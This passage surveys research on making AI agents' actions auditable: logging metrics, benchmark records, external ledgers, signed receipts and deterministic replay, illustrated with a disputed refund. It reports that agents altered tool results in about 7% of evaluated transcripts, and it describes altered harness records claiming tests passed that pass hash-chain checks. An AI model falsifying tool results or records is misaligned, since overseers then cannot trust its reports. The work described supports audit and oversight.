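A verdict on a single action raises further questions, such as who was responsible. Nian and colleagues divide the requirements into five dimensions, each with two metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: the average share of needed fields that survive for those actions |
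| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide the rule? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules the record can decide. Audit detection latency: the time from a violation until the record reveals it |
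| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of actions traceable all the way back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Integrity strength: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Verification cost: the time it takes to check that protection |

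The two metrics for action recoverability, coverage and fidelity, can differ sharply. The shop's debugging log includes the refund, so the action counts as covered. But if reconstructing it takes five fields (time, tool, order, amount and result) and the log has only the time, tool and result, its fidelity is 3/5. The log is not enough to settle whether the refund was within the cap or whether it was confirmed, so its decidability rate is 0 out of 2. Adding the amount settles the first question and raises the rate to 1 out of 2, and adding the conversation as well can settle the second and raise it to 2 out of 2.

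Context can change the meaning of an action that the log records perfectly. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, a person approves an altered version, and the agent sends that version. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of these metrics reach thresholds that the operator sets, but they give no guidance on choosing those thresholds. A high average can also hide important gaps. For example, a log that covers 99% of refunds doesn't help a customer dispute a refund in the other 1%.

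Coverage is hard to measure at all, because the denominator is the number of actions that really took place, and an auditor with only the log doesn't know that number. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, defines a coverage ratio that makes the difficulty explicit:

C = M / N

where N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those for which a validated record exists. N has to come from somewhere other than the log. Suppose the payment company lists 400 refunds and the shop has receipts for 398 of them. Coverage is then 99.5%. If the shop took N from its own receipts, it would get 398 out of 398 and report 100%. Even a ratio of 1 falls short of proof, since an event may be missing from both sides.

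Brömme also proposes attaching a statement of limits to every piece of evidence. An evidence claim in this model has six parts: the event, the property the evidence supports, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, the limitation, and the threat it guards against. For the refund's approval entry, the property might be that the shop recorded an approval and has not altered the entry since. The mechanism would be a signature and a checkpoint, and the assumption would be that nobody had stolen the key. The limitation would be that the entry does not establish what the customer understood. The model is conceptual, and Brömme reports no trial of it.

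All five dimensions apply to rules that a program can check. Two people who read the same complete chat may still disagree about whether "whatever is quickest" counts as confirming a refund. Their disagreement is about meaning, so better records would not end it.

### Approvals and times in recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) searched recorded runs from public benchmarks for the information that such rules need. Two of the collections come from security research. AgentDojo tests agents on data that may contain hostile instructions, and STAC contains 483 sequences of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause harm together.

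None of AgentDojo's 68 tools handles approvals, and none of the 6,899 runs examined contains an approval. In STAC, 6 of the 483 sequences include a tool call that looks like an approval. Both collections record the order of the calls but have no real timestamps, so they can't show whether an agent followed a rule with a time limit. For example, if consent lapses after 24 hours, sending a file 12 hours after consent is allowed and sending it after 48 hours is a violation, but the order of events is the same in both cases.

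In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The user never has a chance to approve a proposed action, so adding an approval field to the logs would not supply the missing approvals.

A third benchmark, tau-bench, is closer to the refund example. It simulates customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer, with an average of about seven user messages per run, and its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. None of its 26 tools handles approvals either, but in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission in a message before the change. The rule applied only to the 88.7% of runs that contain a change, and the user gave explicit permission in about 59% of those. In the rest, the agent may have skipped the confirmation, or the search may have missed unusual wording.

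All 1,039 approvals in tau-bench are in the conversation, so a log of tool calls alone would have omitted them. Kekatos and colleagues propose a record with twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier and the state before and after the action. They add that the fields are useless unless the user gets a turn to approve. Their figures describe research benchmarks, and a company's own logs may be better or worse.

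### When a record exists but is not enough

An auditor in a hurry may check only that a record exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how unreliable that check can be, using 64 synthetic cases that combine eight types of record with eight conditions. One condition leaves the evidence complete. The other seven remove something, such as the policy or the chain of approvals, or make the identities in the record conflict.

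A check that passed any case with a linked trace accepted 56 of the 64 cases, 48 of them wrongly (75% of all cases). A check for a valid data format did equally badly. Requiring a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record, reduced the wrong passes to 32 (50%). All three checks passed every case with a missing approval, a missing policy or conflicting identities.

The percentages depend heavily on the design of the test. Solozobov made only 8 of the 64 cases sufficient, so a check that passed everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often real auditors are misled, and better evidence of which gaps a simple check will miss. Two stricter checks passed all eight sufficient cases and none of the others. One required four kinds of document, and the other tested each type of record against its own rules.

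Solozobov's own scorer follows the method in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), which assesses each property of a decision separately using whatever evidence survives. It matched the stricter checks on whole cases, but only 56.25% of its judgements about individual properties were correct. It could detect that evidence was insufficient but could not reliably identify what was missing, which an auditor needs to know to request the right record.

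A required field can also be present but contain nothing useful. *Record Sufficiency* tested a format for decision records on 164 faulty versions of three synthetic records. Automatic validation rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the other faulty versions. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were empty. The paper distinguishes three properties of a record: conformance, which a program can check; adequacy, which a reader must judge; and fidelity, meaning that the record is true, which cannot be established by checking the record alone.

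The same paper offers a little evidence from real records, though they concern content moderation, not agents. Online platforms in the EU must state their reasons when they restrict content, and they submit these statements to a public database. In 18 of 25 sampled statements, the free text did not explain why the content fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it before the author checked the results.

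### Would logging everything be enough?

There is a good argument for logging everything instead of choosing fields in advance, because nobody can foresee every rule that will matter in a dispute. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace. If the shop had kept only the fields needed to check its $200 cap, it would have thrown away the conversation that the customer's complaint depends on. Logging full messages, arguments and results prevents many such gaps.

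But a harness can log only what passes through it. In state E of the email case, recording more detail about the three logged emails would reveal nothing about the fourth. A log can also lose entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, each with a database crash, the service lost its records of seven decisions that it had already sent out, at least one in each run, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before a crash erases the record of its permission.

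The remedy is to save the record before answering and refuse to answer if saving fails. Shaw tested this design with 155,946 requests under 13 kinds of fault and found that every answered decision had a record. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long, though all the tests ran on a single laptop. The design also recorded 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer, so its log, too, lists decisions rather than completed actions.

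No amount of logging can replace an approval the agent never asked for, or show what the customer understood when she gave one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording for high-risk systems but doesn't say which records would settle a given claim.

Logging everything also costs money and exposes private data. Nian and colleagues suggest choosing which fields to record based on the policies, and Wang says not every deployment needs every item of evidence. The shop could reasonably compromise by keeping the full chat and arguments for each refund and regularly comparing its receipts with the payment company's list. Routine order lookups could have much shorter entries, unless the shop also has rules about who may see a customer's orders.

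## Who has to write the record for it to count as evidence?

A log can contain every field a claim requires and still give the customer no reason to believe it. In the refund dispute, the shop's harness wrote the log and calculated the hash chain that protects it, so she can only check the shop's account against itself. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using coding agents, which find and repair faults in software. They tested what someone who was not present can learn from the harness's record, and whether a second record, written outside the harness, lets that person check it. They call a record "hearsay" if nothing supports it except its writer's word.

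### What harnesses keep today

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only an append-only log that the software itself writes.

A language model did the search and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that passed. Human annotators re-judged some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, most of them coding tools, so closed products and customer-service platforms may keep better or worse records.

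Any of these frameworks could easily add a hash chain, so Dai and colleagues tested whether one would help. They modified aider, a coding harness, to keep a hash chain over its own record and to write false records during the run. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that the model had never produced, saying that every test passed. The chain verified on all 28 records because it detects only changes made after an entry is written, and nobody had made any.

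Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, with no sign that anything had been left out, and 19 of the runs had at least one gap. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent alongside other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and 2 remain unexplained.

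SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused, so these gaps mostly hide attempts rather than completed actions. But attempts can still matter to an investigator, who would want to know if the shop's agent tried to refund $250 before settling on $180.

How often SWE-agent wrote misleading records depended on the model. By the researchers' automatic count, it did so in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An operator could therefore introduce gaps into a fairly good log just by switching models. Of 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

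### What readers can tell from one record

The *Hearsay* benchmark has fourteen tasks. Eight recreate faults from real production incidents in small programs, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) attempted each task twice with a seven-minute limit, giving 140 runs each for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another 84 runs used GPT-5.5 with three of the harnesses.

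Three language models and a panel of 33 volunteers then read the records. Each reader had the harness's record, and the benchmark supplied the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The models had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault, and judge whether somebody had altered the record. Separate groups of volunteers repeated parts of this work.

The models also had to quote the evidence for their answers. A program traced each quotation to its author and counted it as corroborated unless the agent wrote it. In one record, for example, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message restated this as "All checks pass". Only a quotation from the output counts as corroborated. This standard is lenient, because the harness recorded both the tool's output and the agent's message.

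The results below are for the 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, and the last two columns cover 115 records from those runs.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence the program found corroborated | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
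| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers (majority) | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped the models find what had gone wrong. With only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs. The exact scores depend on the grading, though, because they are majority verdicts of three grading models. Under the strictest grader alone, Claude would have scored 72% instead of 91%.

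The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Claude overstated the share that was corroborated by 18 points, Gemini by 55 and DeepSeek by 46. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would overstate it by at least 10 points on those runs, and the gap was 30. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations in the main runs came from material written outside the harness. All of those came from the benchmark's two items, which show the original fault and the final code but nothing that happened in between.

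For the alteration test, a script changed one entry in a copy of each of the 115 records by removing a message, adding one, or rewriting one (for instance, turning a failed test into a pass). The researchers improved the script until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. The detection rates therefore apply to careful changes, and readers would probably notice clumsier ones more often.

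The volunteers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. If an auditor's reviewers had the same rates and one record in a hundred were false, then among 1,000 records they would flag about 4 of the 10 false ones and 99 of the 990 accurate ones. About 96% of the records they flagged would be accurate.

Omissions were especially hard to spot. The researchers showed Claude and DeepSeek the false aider records and some honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did no better than chance, rejecting 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged the invented statement about passing tests in all 14 records that contained it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that statement as the agent's own report every time.

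Readers could do nearly as well with a record made outside the harness as with the harness's own. The researchers also gave them what the sandbox, the isolated environment around the harness, had captured: the programs that ran, the files that changed and the terminal output. With this, the code and the benchmark's two items, but without the harness's record, Claude named the fault in 86% of runs, Gemini in 70% and DeepSeek in 73%.

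### A ledger outside the harness

Whatever a harness writes in its log, it has to call the model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder at each of these two points. A proxy, which relays all traffic between the harness and the model, records each request and reply. Where the harness acts on its environment, another program records each process that starts, each file that changes, and each process's exit code, a number that shows whether the process succeeded. The entries go into a hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot write to, and a public timestamping service dates the latest entry.

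Adding the ledger to the readers' material did little to improve their answers. On the main runs, the rate at which they named the fault moved by two points or less. The corroborated share of their evidence changed little too, rising by 5 points for Claude and falling slightly for the other two. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger shows that the model produced those words, not that they are true. The researchers therefore had a program compare the two accounts. It splits the harness's record into units, each one a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. It then makes two checks:

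1. It looks in the record for each unit in the ledger. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
2. It looks in the ledger for each unit in the record. A unit that is missing from the ledger is a fabrication or a rewrite.

In the refund case, suppose the agent asked the customer, "Would you prefer a replacement?" but the shop's record lacks the question. The omission check would report the missing question. If the record contained a message from the agent saying "you have now confirmed the refund" that the model never produced, the other check would report it.

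The comparison needs exceptions because a harness may legitimately record text that it never exchanged with the model. For example, when a run ends, the last tool output often stays in the record without being sent back to the model. Each exception depends on where the text sits in the record and how it got there, not on its wording, which a forger could copy.

The program found every omission and fabrication in the 28 false aider records. The table shows its results for the other altered records.

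| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

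The DeepSeek row is closer to a real audit than the Claude row, because an auditor would not have a clean original. The program found 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. Its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the records. With only the three kinds of exemption they had named in advance, the program wrongly flagged 37 clean records. Most of these involved the final tool output, an exemption the researchers had made for one record format and then extended to two more. With every exemption they added, the number fell to 1.

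The GPT-5.5 test removes that doubt, since the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The program found 19 of 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. Its check for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The omission check flagged 15 of them, all from SWE-agent and all for tool calls that really were missing. To check that the rules were not too loose, the researchers also compared each of 199 clean records from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs with the ledger from a different run, and the program flagged them all.

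The result in the last row depends on a decoding step that the researchers added to the scoring script they had registered. Opencode keeps its record in a database, and the original script could not properly read the exported copy. It found only 3 of the 8 omissions, which would make the total 47 of 56. With the decoding step, it found all 8. In a separate test against a deliberate adversary, the researchers found one gap in the checks, which a repaired version closed.

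Keeping the ledger takes fairly little storage and time. On the GPT-5.5 runs, it needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. It actually held 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. These figures exclude the staff time needed to set up the ledger and prevent the harness from bypassing the proxy.

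### What the ledger misses

A harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in its own record, and the model side of the ledger would then contain it too. Dai and colleagues built such a case, in which altered software reported to both the model and the record that a failed test had passed. The exit codes at the environment boundary exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. The agent itself can also corrupt a record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that agents had altered tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

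An exit code can show that a program on the shop's computer finished without an error, but not whether the payment company accepted the refund request or for what amount. If the harness reported a failed refund as successful to both the model and the log, the payment company's own record would be the natural place to find the error. The exit code is also the only check on a final tool output that never returns to the model. The one rewrite missed in the 84-run GPT-5.5 test was of such an output.

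The comparison also skips the prompts the harness sends to the model, because nobody outside the harness has confirmed what they contain. In a customer-service chat, those prompts include the customer's messages. If the harness had passed the words "yes, refund me" to the model, the ledger would contain them, but it could not show that the customer typed them, which is what she disputes.

The evidence comes from short coding tasks run on one group's computers. The counts are reliable because the researchers know exactly what they altered, but a real operator might make different changes. Nobody has yet tested the method on a customer-service agent.

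### The operator and the model provider

The ledger is independent of the harness, but the operator runs the sandbox and controls the database. In the refund dispute, the operator is the shop, so a ledger on the shop's servers is still a record kept by one of the parties. It would help the shop catch a faulty harness but would do much less to convince the customer.

The model provider may have its own copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. The comparison program reached the same findings with either copy. An operator who rewrote its ledger could not have changed the provider's copy to match.

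An operator can't count on finding these copies later. When the researchers added cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls (72%) for cline and 234 of 316 (74%) for opencode. According to *Get chat completion* in OpenAI's developer documentation, a developer can retrieve a call only if the request had storage switched on, so the shop makes that choice before anyone knows there will be a dispute. OpenAI also keeps logs for abuse monitoring, but by default only for up to 30 days unless the law or another need requires longer, and the customer in the example complained after a month.

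If the customer gets the provider's copy through the shop, she has to trust that the shop didn't edit it. *AEX* (2026) proposes that the model service return a signed statement with each answer, linking the request to the complete output. The shop could pass this statement on, and anyone could check the signature. The statement would not prove that the answer was true or which version of the model produced it, and model providers would have to change their services to issue it.

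In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) avoid that requirement by having a notary vouch for the encrypted connection between the agent's host and the service, so the provider does not have to change anything. They tested the method on an agent that makes trading decisions. A notarised call typically took less than three times as long as a direct one, a far longer delay than the proxy in *Hearsay* added. The host can still withhold an answer and its proof, so the method can show that a message is genuine but not that the set of messages is complete.

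### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The other main approach records the action where it arrives. For a refund, the payment company would write the record, and it knows the amount and the result first-hand. *Notarized Agents* works this out in a protocol called Sello:

1. The agent presents a signed token that gives it permission to use the service. The token also contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner.
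2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted version with its own key, and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner later searches the log using a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

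Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. The cryptography takes little storage or computing time. In tests on a laptop, a receipt was 467 bytes and took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to check. The tests used a simulated log, so these times don't include the delay of sending receipts to a real one.

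This design protects an agent's owner from the company that runs the agent. In the refund dispute, the shop both owns and runs the agent. The payment company would encrypt the receipt for the shop, so the customer could not read it without the shop's help. The paper sketches an extension that would let a regulator decrypt receipts as well, but nobody has built it.

Sello does not guarantee a complete set of receipts. A log operator could return ten valid receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. The owner could download the whole log, or have the services submit receipts to several logs and search them all. Neither remedy helps with an action that involves no outside service, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign a false receipt.

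The bigger obstacle is adoption, which *Notarized Agents* puts at zero in 2026. Services have little reason to do extra work for somebody else's audit. The paper suggests that regulation might require receipts, or that payment systems might settle only with services that issue them. It also compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and scores none of the seven as having the receiving service sign. That seems too strict, because the paper also says that in Signet, one of the seven, the receiving server signs its responses with its own key.

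x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services, already has a simpler form of receiver-signed receipt. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a seller can switch on an extension that signs an offer before payment and a receipt after delivery. The offer states the price. The receipt gives the web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and, optionally, the transaction's identifier. Together they can show what the seller charged and that it reported delivery, but not what the agent asked for or what it received. The seller returns the receipt with the response and the extension does not file it in a public log, so the buyer's software has to keep it.

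### Who must cooperate

The approaches differ in who has to do the work, which may matter more than their cryptography.

| Approach | Who writes the second record | Who must cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger outside the harness | Software that the operator runs | The operator | The operator can rewrite the ledger |
| Provider's stored calls | The model provider | The operator, by switching storage on, and the provider, by keeping and releasing the copies | Covers only model traffic, and copies may be missing |
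| Signed model responses | The model provider | Every model provider the agent uses | Doesn't show that the output was true |
| Notarised connection | A notary | The operator and the notary | The operator can withhold messages |
| Receiver-signed receipts | The service that receives the action | Each service, the issuer of the tokens, the log operators and whoever keeps the list of service keys | Services have little incentive to take part |

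In Gupta's *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a separate local service beside the agent signs a receipt for every tool call. As with AgentBound, if the shop runs that service, the customer still does not have an independent record.

An operator can start with an outside ledger because keeping one needs nobody's permission, and Dai and colleagues provide good evidence that such a ledger exposes faults in a harness. Disputes with outsiders require a record from someone other than the operator. The payment company's ordinary transaction records may be enough to establish the amount of the refund, without any new protocol.

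The customer's confirmation is harder to establish independently, because her words reach the shop's systems before the model provider or the payment company. If the harness changed "send me a new one" to "yes, refund me" before calling the model, the provider would hold an accurate copy of the false message, and the payment company would correctly record a $180 refund. A chat service run by another company could preserve what she typed, as could a transcript emailed to her right after the chat, while she can still object to a mistake.

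## Can an agent's run be replayed, and what does a replay prove?

Suppose the shop and the customer both accept the record of the refund chat. Either might want to replay the run, but "replay" can mean any of four procedures, which need different stored material and answer different questions.

| Procedure | What somebody must have stored | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checking | The receipts, the trace, and the documents the agent cited | Do these files still fit together, unaltered? |
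| Playback | Every model output, tool result and other outside input, in order | What did the agent see and do at each step? |
| Re-execution | The exact model input, the model version, the sampling settings and seed, and the hardware and software versions | Does this model produce this output from this input? |
| Counterfactual replay | The full state before each step, a working model, and safe stand-ins for the tools | Would the outcome have changed if this step had gone differently? |

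### Re-checking and playback

A program re-checks a record by loading the stored files and repeating the tests on their hashes, links and contents, without running the agent. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed receipts that allow this kind of re-checking for agents that answer questions from documents. Each receipt connects the exact words of a claim to the passage the agent cited, the version of the document, and the events that led to the answer.

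These ties matter because someone can combine genuine records that don't belong together. Suppose the shop's agent told the customer that a replacement would take six weeks, and the shop later supports this with a real citation from another customer's chat. The citation and the trace would each pass a separate check. When Hu and colleagues moved claims between records in this way, a separate citation and trace exposed 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised that to 23%, while the joint receipts exposed 99%. The design relies on the software that records the run, so it would not catch a harness that writes false entries.

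Hu and colleagues report that re-checking a stored run took 1.31 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent took 16.88 seconds, nearly 13,000 times as long. A failed re-check means the stored files have changed, but a rerun may fail to match even when the files are intact, because the model, a tool or the environment may have changed. Both procedures succeeded in more than 99.7% of test runs when the model, settings and documents were all frozen, but few operators can freeze that much.

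Rhodes and Kang list what a record needs for playback: the version of the planning component; fingerprints of the model, policy and memory; the tool descriptions; any random seeds; and the outside inputs, such as the full text of each web response. They sort the things a step depends on into three classes. Some always give the same result, like comparing $180 with the $200 cap. Others vary, but the harness can save a copy, as with the payment company's reply. The rest vary and were not saved. If the harness had looked up the coffee grinder's stock level without logging the answer, playback could not reproduce any step that relied on it.

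Rhodes and Kang prove that a replay reproduces the original result if the record declares and captures every input and the surrounding software is deterministic. A checker can't confirm from the trace alone that every input is there, because an undeclared input leaves no sign in the trace. The proof also covers only the recorded inputs, so it doesn't imply that a payment company, for example, would give the same reply today.

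Rhodes and Kang estimate that the records need little storage. A compressed trace of eight events takes about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day kept for 30 days would take about 330 megabytes. Saved tool results and documents could multiply that by 10 to 100, but the total would still fit on an ordinary laptop. Rhodes and Kang measured the traces on a single-machine prototype but did not measure the saved inputs.

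### Why running the model again gives different words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. An operator can record the random seed, or set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always takes the top-scoring token. Either step should in principle make the output repeatable, but the output of hosted models still varies in practice.

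The main cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The lab also repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same data on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs the models, and got identical results every time. It found that the real problem was not the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, which many engineers had blamed.

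A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The server's software splits up long sums differently depending on that size. The number of other people using the server at 14:31 can therefore affect the rounding in the refund chat, and the shop has no record of that number.

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the same token still scores highest. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. In the refund chat, a swap like this could turn "I can refund" into "I can replace".

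Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine hosted models from seven providers at temperature zero and scored how closely each model's answers matched, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169. The exact scores call for some caution because the stated design (100 prompts, ten times each, on nine models) would take 9,000 calls and the paper reports 5,400, but the gap between the two models is far too wide for that discrepancy to explain. All nine models are also well behind the current ones.

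Changes to the model or to outside data can also prevent an exact replay. By the time the customer complains, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting. Web pages and databases change too. The grinder cost $180 on the day of the refund and $240 a month later, so an agent that looked up the price again would be working from a different figure.

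Tools with side effects are a bigger problem, because simply rerunning the refund would pay the customer a second $180. The usual remedy is to call the model again but feed it the recorded tool results. This works only while the new run makes the same tool calls as the original. If the model now checks whether a replacement is in stock, which it didn't do in the original run, the log has no result to return.

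### Making the output repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of batching. Thinking Machines Lab published "batch-invariant" kernels, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built them into SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. In 50 trials with a small model, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

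The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average than the normal mode with two of the three versions of SGLang's attention software, and 45 to 55% longer with the third. At that time, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Later measurements found larger slowdowns on busy servers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoRun* that batch-invariant kernels can cut the amount of text a server produces by up to 74%. The slowdown also affects users who didn't ask for repeatable output. In a test by Gond and colleagues, eleven ordinary requests ran at a combined 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to about 415.

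Gond and colleagues' system therefore lets the model write at full speed and checks the output afterwards. It recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so that the sums are always done in the same order. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need repeatable output, so a shop could use it for refund chats alone. *MarginGate* (2026) checks even less, only when the scores of competing tokens are close enough for rounding to change which one ranks higher. It set the cut-off for "close enough" using one set of mathematics problems, so it is reliable on other kinds of text only if the cut-off suits them too.

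CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the faster standard kernels always add in the same order. It produced 15 to 324% more text in a given time than batch-invariant kernels. It also beat the check-afterwards method when every request needed repeatable output, because the checking was then so frequent that even batch-invariant kernels were faster. With only one active request, though, most of CoRun's work goes into padding, and it can be slower than batch-invariant kernels.

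CoRun's guarantee holds only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs stay the same. Zhao and colleagues prove the guarantee mathematically, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each. A company that relied on such a system would have to record all of these details and still have the same type of GPU available when a dispute arose. If it used a closed model, only the provider could do the rerun.

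### A dispute settled by recomputation

Where exact repetition is possible, it can decide a dispute. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a platform built around this idea. It fits a variation on the refund case in which the shop pays an outside host to run an open model. The host reports that the model asked for a $180 refund, and the shop suspects that the host secretly used a cheaper model. The dispute would go as follows:

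1. The shop's signed request names the model, the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling rule and the seed.
2. The host runs the model. It encrypts the request and the output and posts them to a public data store with a signed receipt. It has already put down a deposit, called a stake.
3. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the result stands.
4. The shop objects. The network draws a committee of verifiers, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen.
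5. Each verifier reruns the request inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that can prove which program it is running. The decryption key exists only in pieces, which their holders release only to such environments, so the verifiers' staff never see the customer's messages.
6. Each verifier compares its output with the host's, byte by byte, and votes. If at least two thirds find a match, the result stands. Otherwise the host loses its stake, the challenger and verifiers receive part of it, and the committee's majority output replaces the host's.

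Because recomputation happens only after a challenge, most runs cost little extra. The threat of losing the stake is meant to keep hosts honest the rest of the time. Alves and colleagues give the expected gain from cheating as

(1 − π)G − πS

where π is the chance of a challenge, G the gain from an undetected cheat and S the stake. If the host could gain $180 and had staked $18,000, cheating would stop paying once the chance of a challenge rose above about 1%. The formula assumes that every challenge to a false result succeeds.

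In tests, 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs all gave identical hashes, but no hashes matched between an H100 and the older A100. The hash covers the model's raw scores as well as its words, so a difference too small to change the text still causes a mismatch. Deterministic running added 1.8% to the response time, far less than the slowdowns in SGLang. But that test used batches of eight and different software from SGLang, so it is weak evidence of how much a busy server would slow down.

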